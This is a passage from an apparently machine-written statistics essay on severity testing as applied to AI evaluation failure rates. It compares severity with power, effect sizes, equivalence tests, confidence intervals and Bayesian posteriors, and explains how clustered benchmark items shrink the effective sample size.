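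| p₁ | Expected failures | SEV(rate > p₁) | SEV(rate ≤ p₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% (the target) | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2.05% | 2,050 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 2.10% | 2,100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.15% | 2,150 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 2.20% | 2,200 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2.50% (the margin) | 2,500 | practically 0 | practically 1 |

Plotting either severity column against p₁ gives a severity curve. The data are very good evidence that the system misses its target, fairly good evidence that it misses by more than 0.05 percentage points, and poor evidence that it misses by more than 0.1 points. The severity of "at most 2.5%" is within one quadrillionth of 1, so the testers can rule out a discrepancy as large as the margin about as firmly as statistics allows.

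That last claim sets an upper limit, even though the test rejected the null hypothesis and the rule for rejections covers only lower limits. Mayo nevertheless recommends always reporting an upper limit with a rejection in her blog post *How to avoid making mountains out of molehills (using power and severity)*.

### Choosing a severity level

The testers can also fix a severity and solve for the warranted discrepancies. At a severity of 0.95, the largest discrepancy they can infer is about 0.027 percentage points, and the smallest they can rule out is about 0.176 percentage points.

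No rule fixes the severity level to use. In *Power* (Mayo, 2018), part of her book on severe testing, Mayo recommends reporting the p-value with at least two benchmarks, a claim that the data warrant and one that they warrant poorly. This seems wise, because a single level can mislead. Spanos returned to the economic study with 24.7 million observations, where a coefficient of 0.004 had a standard error of 0.002. He found that at a severity of 0.977 the study warranted a discrepancy of at most 0.0000001, and he attributed this to the enormous sample. But 0.977 is one minus the one-sided p-value for a z of 2, so a study of a few hundred observations with the same z would also warrant practically no discrepancy at that level. At a severity of 0.9, the economic study warrants a discrepancy of about 0.0014, roughly a third of the estimate.

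Severity also does not show whether a discrepancy matters. *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Spanos, 2019) discusses an invented physics experiment in which a theory predicts that exactly 20% of particle collisions will be of a certain type. The physicists record 527,135 collisions, of which 106,298, or 20.17%, are of that type. The binomial formula gives a severity of 0.88 to the claim that the true share is above 20.1%. An excess of 0.1 percentage points, if it is real, refutes the theory, but a similar excess leaves the AI system comfortably within its margin.

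### The same failure rate on 1,000 items

If the evaluation had only 1,000 items and the same failure rate, there would be 21 failures and the test would not have rejected the target. If the testers reported only verdicts, readers would see a pass on the small evaluation and a fail on the large one, despite the identical failure rates.

When the test does not reject, the testers look at upper limits on the failure rate, and the most important one is 2.5%. A system with that failure rate would produce 25 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and the observed 21 is 0.81 standard deviations below this average. The severity of "at most 2.5%" is therefore about 0.79, though the normal curve is a rough guide with so few failures, and the exact binomial sum is 0.76. A system that missed its target by the full margin would produce 21 or fewer failures more than a fifth of the time.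 To reach a severity of 0.95, the testers could claim only that the rate is at most about 3.0%, which exceeds the target by twice the margin.

The evaluation that "fails" the system is the more reassuring one, so a buyer who compared two systems by their verdicts alone could prefer the one with less testing. With an observed rate of 2.1%, about 4,100 items are enough to give a severity of 0.95 for the claim that the rate is at most 2.5%, so the testers would not have needed 100,000 items to support that claim.

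### How severity relates to power

People easily confuse power and severity because both are probabilities of getting certain results if some discrepancy is present. But power is calculated using the cut-off for rejection, while severity uses the observed result.

Severity and power are most closely related when a result only just reaches significance, which in the running example happens at 2,073 failures. The severity of "above p₁" is then the probability of a less extreme count if the true rate were p₁, which equals one minus the power against p₁.

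| p₁ | Power against p₁ | SEV(rate > p₁) with 2,073 failures | SEV(rate > p₁) with 2,100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2.05% | 31% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 2.10% | 73% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2.20% | 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.02 |

When a result is just significant, higher power against a discrepancy means lower severity for inferring a discrepancy that large. A result further beyond the cut-off raises the severity of every such claim, as the last column shows.

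A result that just reaches statistical significance indicates a larger effect when the test is less powerful. Many people expect the opposite because they think a more powerful test is a better test. Mayo illustrates the point with two fire alarms in another blog post, *Power howlers return as criticisms of severity*. One goes off when someone burns toast, and the other only when the house is fully ablaze. If an alarm rings while the owner is away, the less sensitive one indicates a bigger fire.

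A significant result from a test with very low power can still support a claim with high severity, provided the test's assumptions hold and nobody picked out the result because it was significant. Mayo gave an example in reply to a reader who had commented that such results are "meaningless". Her example tests whether an average is above 150, with a standard error of 1 and a cut-off of 152. The test's power against a true average of 150.5 is only 0.07. But if the observed average is 152, the severity of "above 150.5" is 0.93, because a true average of 150.5 would have given a lower result 93% of the time. In fields where journals mostly publish significant findings, results often are picked out for being significant, which may be why the reader's view is so common.

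*Power* includes a more realistic case, which Mayo takes from the statistician Stephen Senn. A trial of an asthma treatment measures how much air patients can breathe out in one second. Doctors regard an improvement of 200 millilitres as clinically relevant, and with 200 patients in each group the trial has a power of over 99% to detect it. The treated patients do better by 90 millilitres, which is significant at the 2.5% level. This result does not show an improvement of 200 millilitres, even though the trial was designed to detect one. The severity of "more than 200" is only 0.007, compared with 0.41 for "more than 100" and 0.81 for "more than 50". The treatment probably works, but the trial is strong evidence against a clinically relevant benefit.

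If a test has high power against a discrepancy of a certain size, it would very probably have rejected had the discrepancy been that large, so its failure to reject is good evidence that the discrepancy is smaller. When a test does not reject, its power against p₁ is a lower limit on the severity of the claim "at most p₁", but the severity can be much higher. In an example from Mayo and Spanos, the null hypothesis is that an average is no higher than 12, and the standard error is 0.2. The power against 12.2 is only 0.17, so a tester who relied on power could never infer from a non-rejection that the average is at most 12.2. That caution is justified if the sample average just misses the cut-off, where the severity is also 0.17, but not if the sample average is 11.8, where the severity is 0.98.

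### The fallacies of rejection and acceptance

*Severity and Trustworthy Evidence* (Spanos, 2022) distinguishes two common mistakes. The fallacy of rejection is to treat evidence against the null hypothesis as evidence for a particular alternative. The fallacy of acceptance is to treat a lack of evidence against the null hypothesis as evidence for it. Large samples make the first mistake more likely, and small samples make the second more likely. In both cases, someone infers a claim that agrees with the data, which satisfies S-1, but does not check S-2.

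Concluding from the 2,100 failures that the system misses its target by an important amount is an example of the fallacy of rejection. The claim that the failure rate is above 2.5% has a severity of practically zero. *Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) applies severity to the same problem in tests of whether numerical data follow Benford's law, a predicted pattern in their digits. These tests typically use very large samples.

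To show the effect of sample size, Mayo and Spanos compare three tests that all give a z of 1.96, with samples of 25, 100 and 400. The null value is 12 and the standard deviation is 2. In their caption, they list the severities of the claim that the mean is above 12.1 as 0.933, 0.833 and 0.500, but these figures fit "above 12.2" better. Recalculating gives 0.93, 0.83 and 0.48 for 12.2, and 0.96, 0.93 and 0.83 for 12.1. Severity falls as the sample grows in either case, so the slip doesn't affect their point.

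For failure counts too, severity at a given p-value falls as the number of items grows. At a p-value of about 0.012, the claim that the failure rate is above 2.05% has a severity of 0.97 with 10,000 items, 0.87 with 100,000 and 0.10 with 1,000,000.

Spanos considers it more realistic to hold the estimate fixed, rather than the z-score, as the sample grows. Severity then increases for any claim that the rate exceeds some value below the estimate. With 21,000 failures in a million items, the severity of "above 2.05%" rises to 0.9998, and the severity of "above 2.15%" drops to 0.0003. The severity curve approaches a vertical drop at the observed rate, so more items make the answer more precise without making the discrepancy look bigger.

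Treating an excess as evidence for a particular cause is also a fallacy of rejection. Mayo and Spanos suppose that the average in their example is a concentration of lead in blood, and note that an excess would not support any specific explanation of it. Similarly, a developer might blame the system's excess failures on its latest round of training. The test would have been just as likely to produce 2,100 failures if something else had caused them, so it has not tested that explanation.

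Concluding from 21 failures in 1,000 items that the system meets its target would be the fallacy of acceptance. The claim that the failure rate is at most 2.0% has a severity of about 0.41, which equals the p-value. Apart from ties, the two are always equal for the null hypothesis itself. A large p-value therefore gives at most modest support to the claim that a system meets or beats its target, unless the observed rate is well below the target.

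Mayo and Spanos illustrate the mistake with a character called Ms Rosy. She uses the test with a null value of 12 and a standard error of 0.2, and gets a sample average of 12.3, just short of the 12.4 needed to reject the null. She infers that the true average is at most 12.1. If it were 12.1, the test would have given a higher result only 16% of the time, so the severity of her claim is 0.16. The same data support the claim that the true average is at most 13, with a severity of more than 0.999. How useful that is to her depends on whether an excess of 1 over the null value would matter.

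## Severity compared with other remedies, and the objections to it

Severity is one of several answers to the excess power objection, and some of the others are older and simpler. Testers can require stronger evidence when samples are larger, report the size of a departure instead of a p-value, test the margin instead of the target, or report confidence intervals.

### Demanding stronger evidence from larger samples

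Lehmann wanted to stop Type II errors from becoming much rarer than Type I errors. In the running example, the testers could make the two equally likely, with a Type II error defined as passing a system that misses its target by the full margin of 0.5 percentage points. They would then fail any system with an observed rate of about 2.24% or more, and each error would have a probability of about one in 20 million. The observed rate of 2.1% would pass, but a system with a true rate of 2.3% would fail about 90% of the time, even though it is inside the margin. In effect, the testers would be sorting systems by whether their observed rates are closer to 2.0% or 2.5%.

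Some textbooks list stricter significance levels for larger samples. Spanos gives a version in which the level falls from 0.05 for 100 observations to 0.0001 for 10,000 and 0.00000001 for 200,000. On that scale, the running example's p-value of 0.012 is far from significant. In 2017, Benjamin and colleagues made a better-known proposal to lower the level from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, whatever the sample size. The example's 2,100 failures would be about 15 too few to reach that level.

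Lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5% across the board only postpones the problem. If the observed rate stayed at 2.1%, the 5% test would begin to reject at about 53,000 items and the 0.5% test at about 130,000. Testers would also miss more real departures. In an evaluation of 10,000 items, the power to detect a departure as large as the margin would fall from 96% to 81%. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, criticises Benjamin and colleagues for not quantifying the increase in missed departures.

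The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1982 that the p-value be rescaled instead. Multiplying it by √(n/100), and capping the result at 0.5, makes it comparable with a p-value from 100 observations. In the running example, 0.012 becomes 0.38. The Bayes factor in Lindley's paradox also grows in proportion to √n when z stays the same, so the rescaling brings the p-value closer to a Bayesian assessment. But if the observed rate stays at 2.1%, even the rescaled p-value drops below 0.05 at about 180,000 items.

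Spanos accepts that such rules soften the problem but calls them ad hoc, since someone has to pick 100 as the standard and the thresholds shrink towards zero. The statistician Art Owen makes what seems a better objection in his review of Mayo's book, which Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019) included in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*. Owen thinks stricter levels "smush statistical and practical significance into one decision criterion", and that nobody can separate them afterwards. A reader who learns only that the test did not reject cannot tell that the system probably misses its target slightly.

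### Effect sizes

An effect size measures how far the data lie from the null hypothesis. It leaves out the factor √n, so it does not tend to grow with the sample size. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, which deals with sources such as electronic health records, explains that effect sizes are appealing because big data changes the question from "can we find it?" to "is it worth finding?"

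The simplest effect size in the running example is the observed excess of 0.1 percentage points. Psychologists often divide the effect by the standard deviation of a single observation, which gives a measure called Cohen's d. Here d is 0.001/0.14, or about 0.007. By convention a d of 0.2 is "small", and a system would have to fail 4.8% of the time to reach it. The margin has a d of only 0.036, so anyone who relied on the convention would dismiss a departure that the testers have agreed is important.

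Small effects can matter. The physicist Robert Cousins, another contributor to the Gelman and colleagues collection, recalls an experiment that counted something like ten billion electrons scattering to the left or right. The proportion differed from one half by about one part in ten thousand, which would be a d of 0.0002. A theory by Steven Weinberg and others had predicted this difference, and the result soon led to a Nobel Prize.

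Spanos (2024) makes a different complaint in *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence*, that an effect size is a single estimate with no allowance for chance. His example is births in Cyprus in 1995, when 5,152 of 9,869 newborns were boys, or 52.2%. The claim that the underlying share is above 52.2% has a severity of only 0.5, and the threshold must drop to about 51.6% for the severity to reach 0.9. Similarly, 21 failures in 1,000 items and 2,100 in 100,000 have the same effect size, although only the larger evaluation can rule out the margin. The complaint is sound when someone reports only an effect size, but adding a standard error would answer it.

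### Testing against the margin

In a minimum-effect test, the null hypothesis is that the departure is no larger than the margin. Owen suggests this test for decisions where a small improvement would not justify a change. In the running example, the null hypothesis would be that the true rate is at most 2.5%, and the testers would need about 2,580 failures to reject it. The test can still have excess power, since with enough items it would reject for a true rate of 2.51%, but the testers have already said that they would act on a rate that high.

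A minimum-effect test does not show that a system is within the margin. It would not reject its null hypothesis after 2,100 failures in 100,000 items, or after 21 in 1,000, even though a rate above 2.5% remains quite possible with the smaller sample.

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the departure is at least as large as the margin, and testers who reject it conclude that the departure is smaller. If departures in both directions matter, they run one test for each direction. When only one direction matters, as here, statisticians usually call the test a non-inferiority test. The certification test by Feng and colleagues has the same form but uses the threshold itself instead of the margin. For 2,100 failures in 100,000 items, the p-value against a rate of 2.5% is less than one quadrillionth. For 21 in 1,000 it is 0.24, so the smaller evaluation cannot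 establish that the system is within the margin.

The table applies these methods to the same observed rate of 2.1% at three sample sizes.

| Method | 1,000 items | 100,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the 2.0% target at the 5% level | Does not reject | Rejects | Rejects |
| The same test at the 0.5% level | Does not reject | Does not reject | Rejects |
| Good's rescaled p-value | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.00000000005 |
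| Cohen's d | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Minimum-effect test: is the rate above 2.5%? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Equivalence test: is the rate below 2.5%? | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| 90% confidence interval | 1.4% to 2.8% | 2.03% to 2.17% | 2.08% to 2.12% |

Only the equivalence test and the confidence interval distinguish the evaluation too small to rule out the margin from the two large enough to do so.

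The equivalence test uses the same calculation as the severity of "at most 2.5%", so severity adds nothing to the test if everyone agrees on the margin. It helps when readers disagree about the margin. A buyer who can tolerate a departure of only 0.15 points learns little from a test against a margin of 0.5 points, but can read the severity of "at most 2.15%", which is 0.86, from the severity curve.

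### Confidence bounds under another name

Owen prefers confidence intervals at one or more levels because they show statistical and practical significance separately. He labels results that are statistically significant but practically insignificant, like the running example's, "We could have used less data". The label fits the example because about 4,100 items would have been enough to rule out the margin at a severity of 0.95.

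Owen sees no advantage in severity over a confidence interval, and the running example supports this view. The 95% lower confidence bound is about 2.03%, and the claim that the rate is above 2.03% has a severity of 0.95. Mayo and Spanos's general rules for interpreting a test also have the same form as confidence bounds. After a rejection, for example, they infer that the true average is above the observed average minus some number of standard errors, which depends only on the severity they want. Owen says that to show severity is better, its defenders would have to explain why a value inside the interval should be implausible if it fails on severity, or why a value outside the interval should be plausible if it passes. No value fits either description when the confidence level and the severity level match.

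Mayo and Spanos reply that an interval treats all the values in it "on a par". In their example, the null value is 12, the standard error is 0.2 and the observed average is 12.4. The one-sided 97.5% interval contains everything above 12, including 12.5. Yet the claim that the true average is above 12.5 has a severity of only 0.31, so the data are poor evidence for it. The psychologist Brian Haig, who supports Mayo's approach, makes the same criticism in the Gelman and colleagues collection and recommends drawing several intervals at different confidence levels instead of one.

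This is a fair criticism of people who report a single interval and ask only whether some value is inside it, but it is less fair to intervals themselves. "Above 12" does not imply that the average is above 12.5. If the testers report lower bounds at every confidence level, those bounds include 12.5 as the 31% lower bound. The full set of bounds, which statisticians call a confidence distribution, contains the whole severity curve. Haig's series of intervals is a step toward reporting that full set.

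Two parts of the reply hold up, though neither is numerical. The first is a reason for trusting the particular result. A confidence level describes how often a procedure would be right over many repetitions, whereas Mayo and Spanos argue that a system with a lower failure rate would very probably have produced fewer failures than were observed in this case. Machete counts this as an improvement on confidence intervals. The second is the habit of reporting claims that the data support poorly. Hardly anyone publishes a 31% confidence bound, but reporting that the claim "above 12.5" has a severity of 0.31 is a useful warning to readers who hoped for a large effect.

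Owen also suspects that severity shares a weakness with power calculations made after the data are in, which often depend on a very uncertain estimate of the true effect. That seems mistaken, because a severity calculation uses a value that the tester states and doesn't require an estimate of the true one. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* raises a stronger objection, which is that the largest warranted discrepancy depends on a severity threshold, another arbitrary probability to choose.

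### The study with 24.7 million observations

The choice of threshold matters a great deal in the economic study that Spanos uses to show spurious significance, where the coefficient was 0.004 and the standard error 0.002. To find the largest warranted discrepancy, one subtracts a number of standard errors, k, from the estimate:

| Severity required | k | Largest warranted discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
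| 0.977 | 2.00 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.0014 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.0023 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0040 |

Spanos chose a severity of 0.977 "in light of" the sample size, but because z is 2, the warranted discrepancy at that level is about zero, and it would be about zero at any sample size with the same z. Spanos uses a severity of 0.8 for two examples with 100 observations in the same paper. At 0.8, the warranted discrepancy in the economic study is 0.0023, more than half the estimate.

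The coefficient would have lost its significance with slightly fewer observations, but so would any barely significant result. For example, a study with 100 observations and a z of 2 would lose its significance with 96.

Spanos anticipates the objection that the significant result is correct because even a tiny discrepancy is different from zero. He answers that statistical inference deals in approximations and never in "a binary choice of right and wrong". This is reasonable, but it also counts against the word "spurious", which is a binary verdict on a coefficient that the data put between roughly 0 and 0.008.

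The example therefore shows moderate evidence for a positive coefficient, not spurious significance, though nobody has established that the coefficient is important. Spanos notes that 0.004 is a very small effect by Cohen's measure, about 0.0004 standard deviations. Economists would have to judge whether a shift of that size matters across a whole population, since this can't be determined from a severity level.

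The same study contains a better example. In one of the many pairs of averages it compares, both averages are reported as 2.51, yet the p-value for the difference is 0.0056. Since both round to 2.51, they differ by at most 0.01, or 0.4%. That difference is trivial for most purposes, and readers can see this without a severity calculation.

### Does severity settle down as the sample grows?

Glymour (2026), in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, argues that severity lacks a basic virtue of significance tests, whose power against any given discrepancy approaches 1 as the sample grows. This happens because the cut-off for rejection stays fixed while the results move away from it. Severity uses the observed result as its cut-off, so the cut-off moves with the results, and severity need not approach 1.

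Suppose the true average is μ₁, and someone calculates the severity of the claim that it is above μ₁. The observed result is a random draw from the distribution used in the calculation, and the severity is the fraction of that distribution below the result. The severity is therefore equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Someone who accepts all claims with a severity above 0.95 will accept this false claim 5% of the time, however large the sample. Glymour concludes that testers must raise the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows if they want the rate of such errors to fall towards zero.

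The mathematics is right, but it applies only when the claim's boundary equals the true value. For any other fixed boundary, severity converges to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. The next table gives the median severity of three claims when a system's true failure rate is 2.10%.

| Items | "Above 2.05%" (true) | "Above 2.10%" (boundary) | "Above 2.15%" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
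| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9998 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

In the middle column, severity varies as much from one evaluation to the next with a million items as with a thousand. The p-value behaves the same way when the null hypothesis is exactly true, which is why a 5% test keeps a Type I error rate of 5% however large the sample. The error does little harm, because someone who concludes that the rate is above 2.10% when it is exactly 2.10% is wrong by the smallest possible margin.

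Glymour adds that no single schedule for raising the threshold works for all discrepancies, and that smaller discrepancies need a faster rise. This seems to misidentify the problem. By Glymour's own argument, the chance of wrongly accepting a claim at its boundary is one minus the threshold, whatever the boundary is. The problem is with true claims, because for any sample size, some systems exceed the boundary by so little that the testers will usually fail to detect it.

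Spanos has in effect accepted part of Glymour's advice. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* recommends a higher severity benchmark for larger samples, using 0.7 with 20 observations and 0.9 with about 10,000, but gives no formula for the increase. This recommendation weakens the complaint that stricter significance levels are ad hoc, because raising the severity benchmark with sample size is the same kind of adjustment.

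### Tests that may stop early

Testers sometimes check results partway through an evaluation and stop if the system is clearly failing. Mayo insists that an analysis must account for such stopping rules. Corey Yanofsky, a data scientist whose comments Gelman and colleagues also include, worked out how these rules affect severity.

Calculating severity requires ordering the possible results from less to more extreme, and a test that can stop at different points allows more than one ordering. Under the ordering preferred in the literature, a result that stops the test early counts as more extreme than any later result. Yanofsky devised a test in which, under this ordering, the severity curve has a real chance of never converging on the true value, even as information grows without limit. The other orderings Yanofsky found had the same defect.

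A small change to the running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the testers had planned to stop after the first 1,000 items if they saw 25 or more failures, but they saw fewer and carried on. To find the severity of "above 2.05%", they assume a rate of exactly 2.05%. At that rate they would have stopped early about 18% of the time, and each of those early stops counts as more extreme than the result they got. The severity therefore cannot exceed about 0.82. The same limit would apply even after a billion items with a failure rate of 2.1%, when the claim would be obviously true.

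The objection does not affect an evaluation with a fixed number of items. It also applies to p-values and confidence bounds that use the same ordering, which are limited in the same way. It is more damaging to Mayo's philosophical case, because severity is supposed to explain why error probabilities measure evidence, and here a correctly calculated error probability gives an answer that no sensible tester would accept.

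### Paying for a second look

Cella and Martin, in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, object that severity lets testers choose which claims to examine after seeing the result, without adjusting for that choice. Their alternative gives each claim two numbers, a possibility and a support. A claim's possibility is low when the data conflict with the claim, and its support is one minus the possibility of the opposite claim. A claim and its opposite can both have zero support, which represents not knowing whether the claim is true. The chance that even one false claim gets a support of 0.95 or more is at most 5%, however many claims a tester examines and however the data influence which ones they choose.

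If the tester starts from Mayo's one-sided test and the test rejects, support equals severity. If the test does not reject, every upper limit gets zero support. Then 21 failures in 1,000 items would not support even the claim that the system fails less than half the time. Cella and Martin argue that this is unavoidable for anyone who keeps the original 5% test and also wants to cap the total error rate at 5%, but admit it is not fully satisfactory.

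They get better results from a version that treats both directions alike from the start. In one of Mayo's examples, the water a plant discharges should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and the measurements average 151 with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is at most 152 has a severity of 0.84 and a support of 0.68. For normally distributed data, support equals twice the severity, minus one, whenever the severity is above 0.5.

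A support of 0.95 therefore requires a severity of 0.975. In the running example, this slightly widens the range of rates that the testers cannot exclude, from 2.03–2.17% to about 2.01–2.19%, which is still far below the margin. The complaint behind this requirement is fair, because testers who report a lower and an upper limit, each at a severity of 0.95, have a 10% chance of getting one of them wrong.

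### The probability that a claim is true

Decision-makers usually want to know how probable a claim is. Severity does not measure this, but its value often matches the claim's Bayesian posterior probability. Yanofsky points out that the two are equal in Mayo's standard examples under a reference prior, a conventional prior meant to add as little information as possible. They also agree for failure counts. With a uniform prior over all failure rates, the posterior probability that the system in the running example fails more than 2.05% of the time is 0.87, the same as the severity. (The earlier result of 71 to 1 in favour of the target arose because the prior used there put half of its probability on a rate of exactly 2.0%.) *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* concludes that the most natural interpretation of a severity curve is Bayesian.

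Severity and Bayesian probability differ when there is real prior information. Suppose the failure rates of many earlier versions of the system clustered around 2.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. A Bayesian who used this as the prior would put the probability of a rate above 2.05% at about 0.56. The severity would still be 0.87, because it depends only on the present test. Mayo and Spanos regard this as an advantage, since they see no objective way to justify a prior. A manager who knows the system's history may feel that the severity calculation leaves out useful evidence.

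In *Error and Inference*, a Bayesian review of a book that Mayo and Spanos edited, Robert (2011) asks why a Bayes factor would not satisfy the severity principle as well as a p-value does. Haig answers that Bayes factors compare hypotheses but don't measure how effectively a method would have detected an error. Robert also finds the discrepancy puzzling, because its meaning is unclear if the data determine it, and choosing it looks like "an extreme form of prior selection" if the statistician does so.

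Neither description quite fits the running example. The testers can calculate the severity of every discrepancy, so they don't need to choose one. They do choose the margin, but this means judging which failure rates would be harmful, not which are likely, as they would when choosing a prior. Someone can think a failure rate of 2.5% is very improbable and still believe that a system should be withdrawn if it reaches that rate.

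Robert's later review, in the collection by Gelman and colleagues, makes the more practical criticism that Mayo's book works almost entirely with normal models that have one or two unknown quantities. Robert calls this "testing in Flatland", and it is unclear how severity would apply to a model with many unknowns. The running example is just as simple, because it describes the whole system with a single failure rate.

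### Two meanings of a relevant difference

An equivalence test is useful only if its margin is well chosen, and the same is true of a severity report used to make a decision. In *Relevant significance?*, which is about clinical trials, Senn (2025) shows how easy it is to choose the wrong margin. Senn distinguishes the difference one would not like to miss from the smaller difference one would be happy to find.

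Suppose the planners of a trial do not want to miss a benefit of 1 unit, so they choose a sample size that gives a two-sided 5% test 80% power to detect it. The standard error is then 1/2.8, or about 0.36. If they later also require an observed benefit of at least 1, a treatment with a true benefit of exactly 1 succeeds only half the time, because its estimate is as likely to fall below 1 as above it. Senn's solution is to judge the result against a smaller benefit than the one used for planning. If that threshold is 0.7, any significant result also counts as relevant, so the power stays at 80%.

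In the comments below Senn's post, Mayo worried that people would take an observed benefit of 0.7 as evidence of a true benefit that large. The claim that the true benefit is above 0.7 would have a severity of only 0.5. At a severity of 0.95, the result warrants only the claim that the true benefit is 0.11 or more. Senn agreed that an observed difference may not be the true one, and replied that a trial designed to do one thing well cannot be expected to do others without more resources.

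AI testers could make the same mistake with a margin of 2.5%. If they agree to act only when the observed failure rate is at least 2.5%, they will miss about half of the systems whose true rate is 2.5%, however many items they use. If they agree to act unless they can rule out a rate of 2.5% at a severity of 0.95, they will miss only about 5% of those systems. With 100,000 items, the two rules disagree only when the observed rate is between about 2.42% and 2.5%. With 1,000 items, that range starts at 1.7%, so a system with an observed rate below its 2.0% target could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

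## When test items are not independent

Every severity in the running example comes from the binomial formula, which treats the 100,000 items as independent. If failures are clustered, the failure count will vary more from one evaluation to the next than the formula predicts, and the severities will be wrong. If the actual variance were ten times the assumed one, a claim with a calculated severity of 0.95 would have an actual severity of only 0.70.

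Spanos therefore requires "statistical adequacy" before anyone relies on such a figure. A statistical model is adequate if its probabilistic assumptions are approximately valid for the data. Spanos calls the error probabilities that testers calculate from the model "nominal". If the model is adequate, they are close to the actual error probabilities.

Spanos often warns that a nominal 5% test can have an actual error rate near 97%. The figure comes from a simulation in *Statistical Model Validation* (Spanos, 2023). In each of 10,000 data sets, one quantity depended on another and also drifted steadily over time, but the fitted model left out the drift. A 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis 77% of the time with 50 observations and 97% of the time with 100. More data made the test worse because the estimates converged on the wrong values. When the data had no drift, the test rejected the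 hypothesis about 5% of the time at both sample sizes.

Spanos (2006), in *Statistical Induction, Severe Testing, and Model Validation*, calculates the effect of ignoring dependence among 100 observations when every two have a correlation of 0.05. The actual error rate of a 5% test rises to 25%, and a 95% confidence interval contains the true value only 58% of the time. The test also detects large departures from the null hypothesis less often, with its power against a departure of 0.3 standard deviations falling from 0.91 to 0.71.

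Spanos offers this in reply to people who say that all models are slightly wrong and that slight errors do little harm. A correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance of the average by almost six, because all 4,950 pairs of observations share it.

### How items become related

Many evaluations contain groups of related items, though few have a correlation between every two items. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems, contains many versions of each problem template, and SWE-bench takes all its programming tasks from 12 software repositories, as Qiu (2026) points out in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. A model that misunderstands a template will tend to fail on all its versions. Safety testers also create groups of related items when they paraphrase one harmful request many times. Reading tests ask several questions about the same passage, and exams such as MMLU group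 their questions by subject. Testers may also run the same item repeatedly, or ask an AI judge to grade the same answer several times.

Suppose n items fall into groups of m, items in different groups are independent, and each result has variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for failures. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the results of two items in the same group. It usually lies between 0, when those results are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1, when they are always identical.

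The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of the items' variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of items. The variances add up to nσ². Each item shares its group with m − 1 others, and each of those pairs has a covariance of ρσ², so the pairs add n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the failure rate:

variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent items. The part in square brackets is the design effect, which Qiu traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally precise:

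effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, this is simply n. If ρ is 1, it is the number of groups, because each group then contains only one item's worth of information. (When groups differ in size, people usually put the average size into the formula, which understates the effect if a few groups are very large.)

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, however many items the testers add to each group. If a developer generated all 100,000 items from ten templates and ρ were 0.1, the evaluation would provide about as much information as 100 independent items. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a milder example in which safety prompts come in groups of 25 with the same ρ, and the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

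### The running example in groups

Suppose the testers' 100,000 items consist of 2,000 groups of 50, with ρ = 0.1. If one item fails, another item in its group has about a 12% chance of failing instead of 2%. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so every standard error grows by a factor of √5.9, or about 2.43. The z-score falls from 2.26 to 0.93, and the test no longer rejects the target.

The testers correct a severity by dividing the distance between the observed rate and the claim's boundary by the larger standard error. For "at most 2.5%", this reduces the distance from 8.1 standard errors to 3.3, and the severity is still above 0.999.

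The last column of the table uses groups of 45 and ρ = 0.896, values reported for a real benchmark. With these values, if one item fails, another in its group has a 90% chance of failing. The 2,100 failures could come from about 50 groups in which nearly every item failed, and the testers would learn little more from them than from 50 independent failures.

| | Independent items | Groups of 50, ρ = 0.1 | Groups of 45, ρ = 0.896 |
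|---|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | 5.9 | 40.4 |
| Effective sample size | 100,000 | 16,900 | 2,500 |
| z against the 2.0% target | 2.26 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| SEV(rate > 2.05%) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| SEV(rate ≤ 2.5%) | practically 1 | 0.9996 | 0.90 |
| Lowest upper limit at a severity of 0.95 | 2.18% | 2.29% | 2.63% |

The rejection of the target is fragile, since a design effect of 1.9 is enough to remove it, and in groups of 50 a ρ of only 0.018 produces that. The claim that the rate is at most 2.5% has a severity of at least 0.95 until the design effect reaches about 24, which would take a ρ of 0.47. So the excess items that made the significance test oversensitive also make the more useful conclusion robust to considerable dependence.

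### What researchers have measured

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark about choosing the right maintenance action when a sensor reading on a boiler, chiller or similar machine triggers an alert. Its 5,180 questions of the main type all derive from 118 expert-written rules, or about 45 questions per rule. The reported intraclass correlation within a rule averages 0.896 over 30 models, which reduces the effective sample size to between 127 and 133, depending on the model. For a model with 75% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

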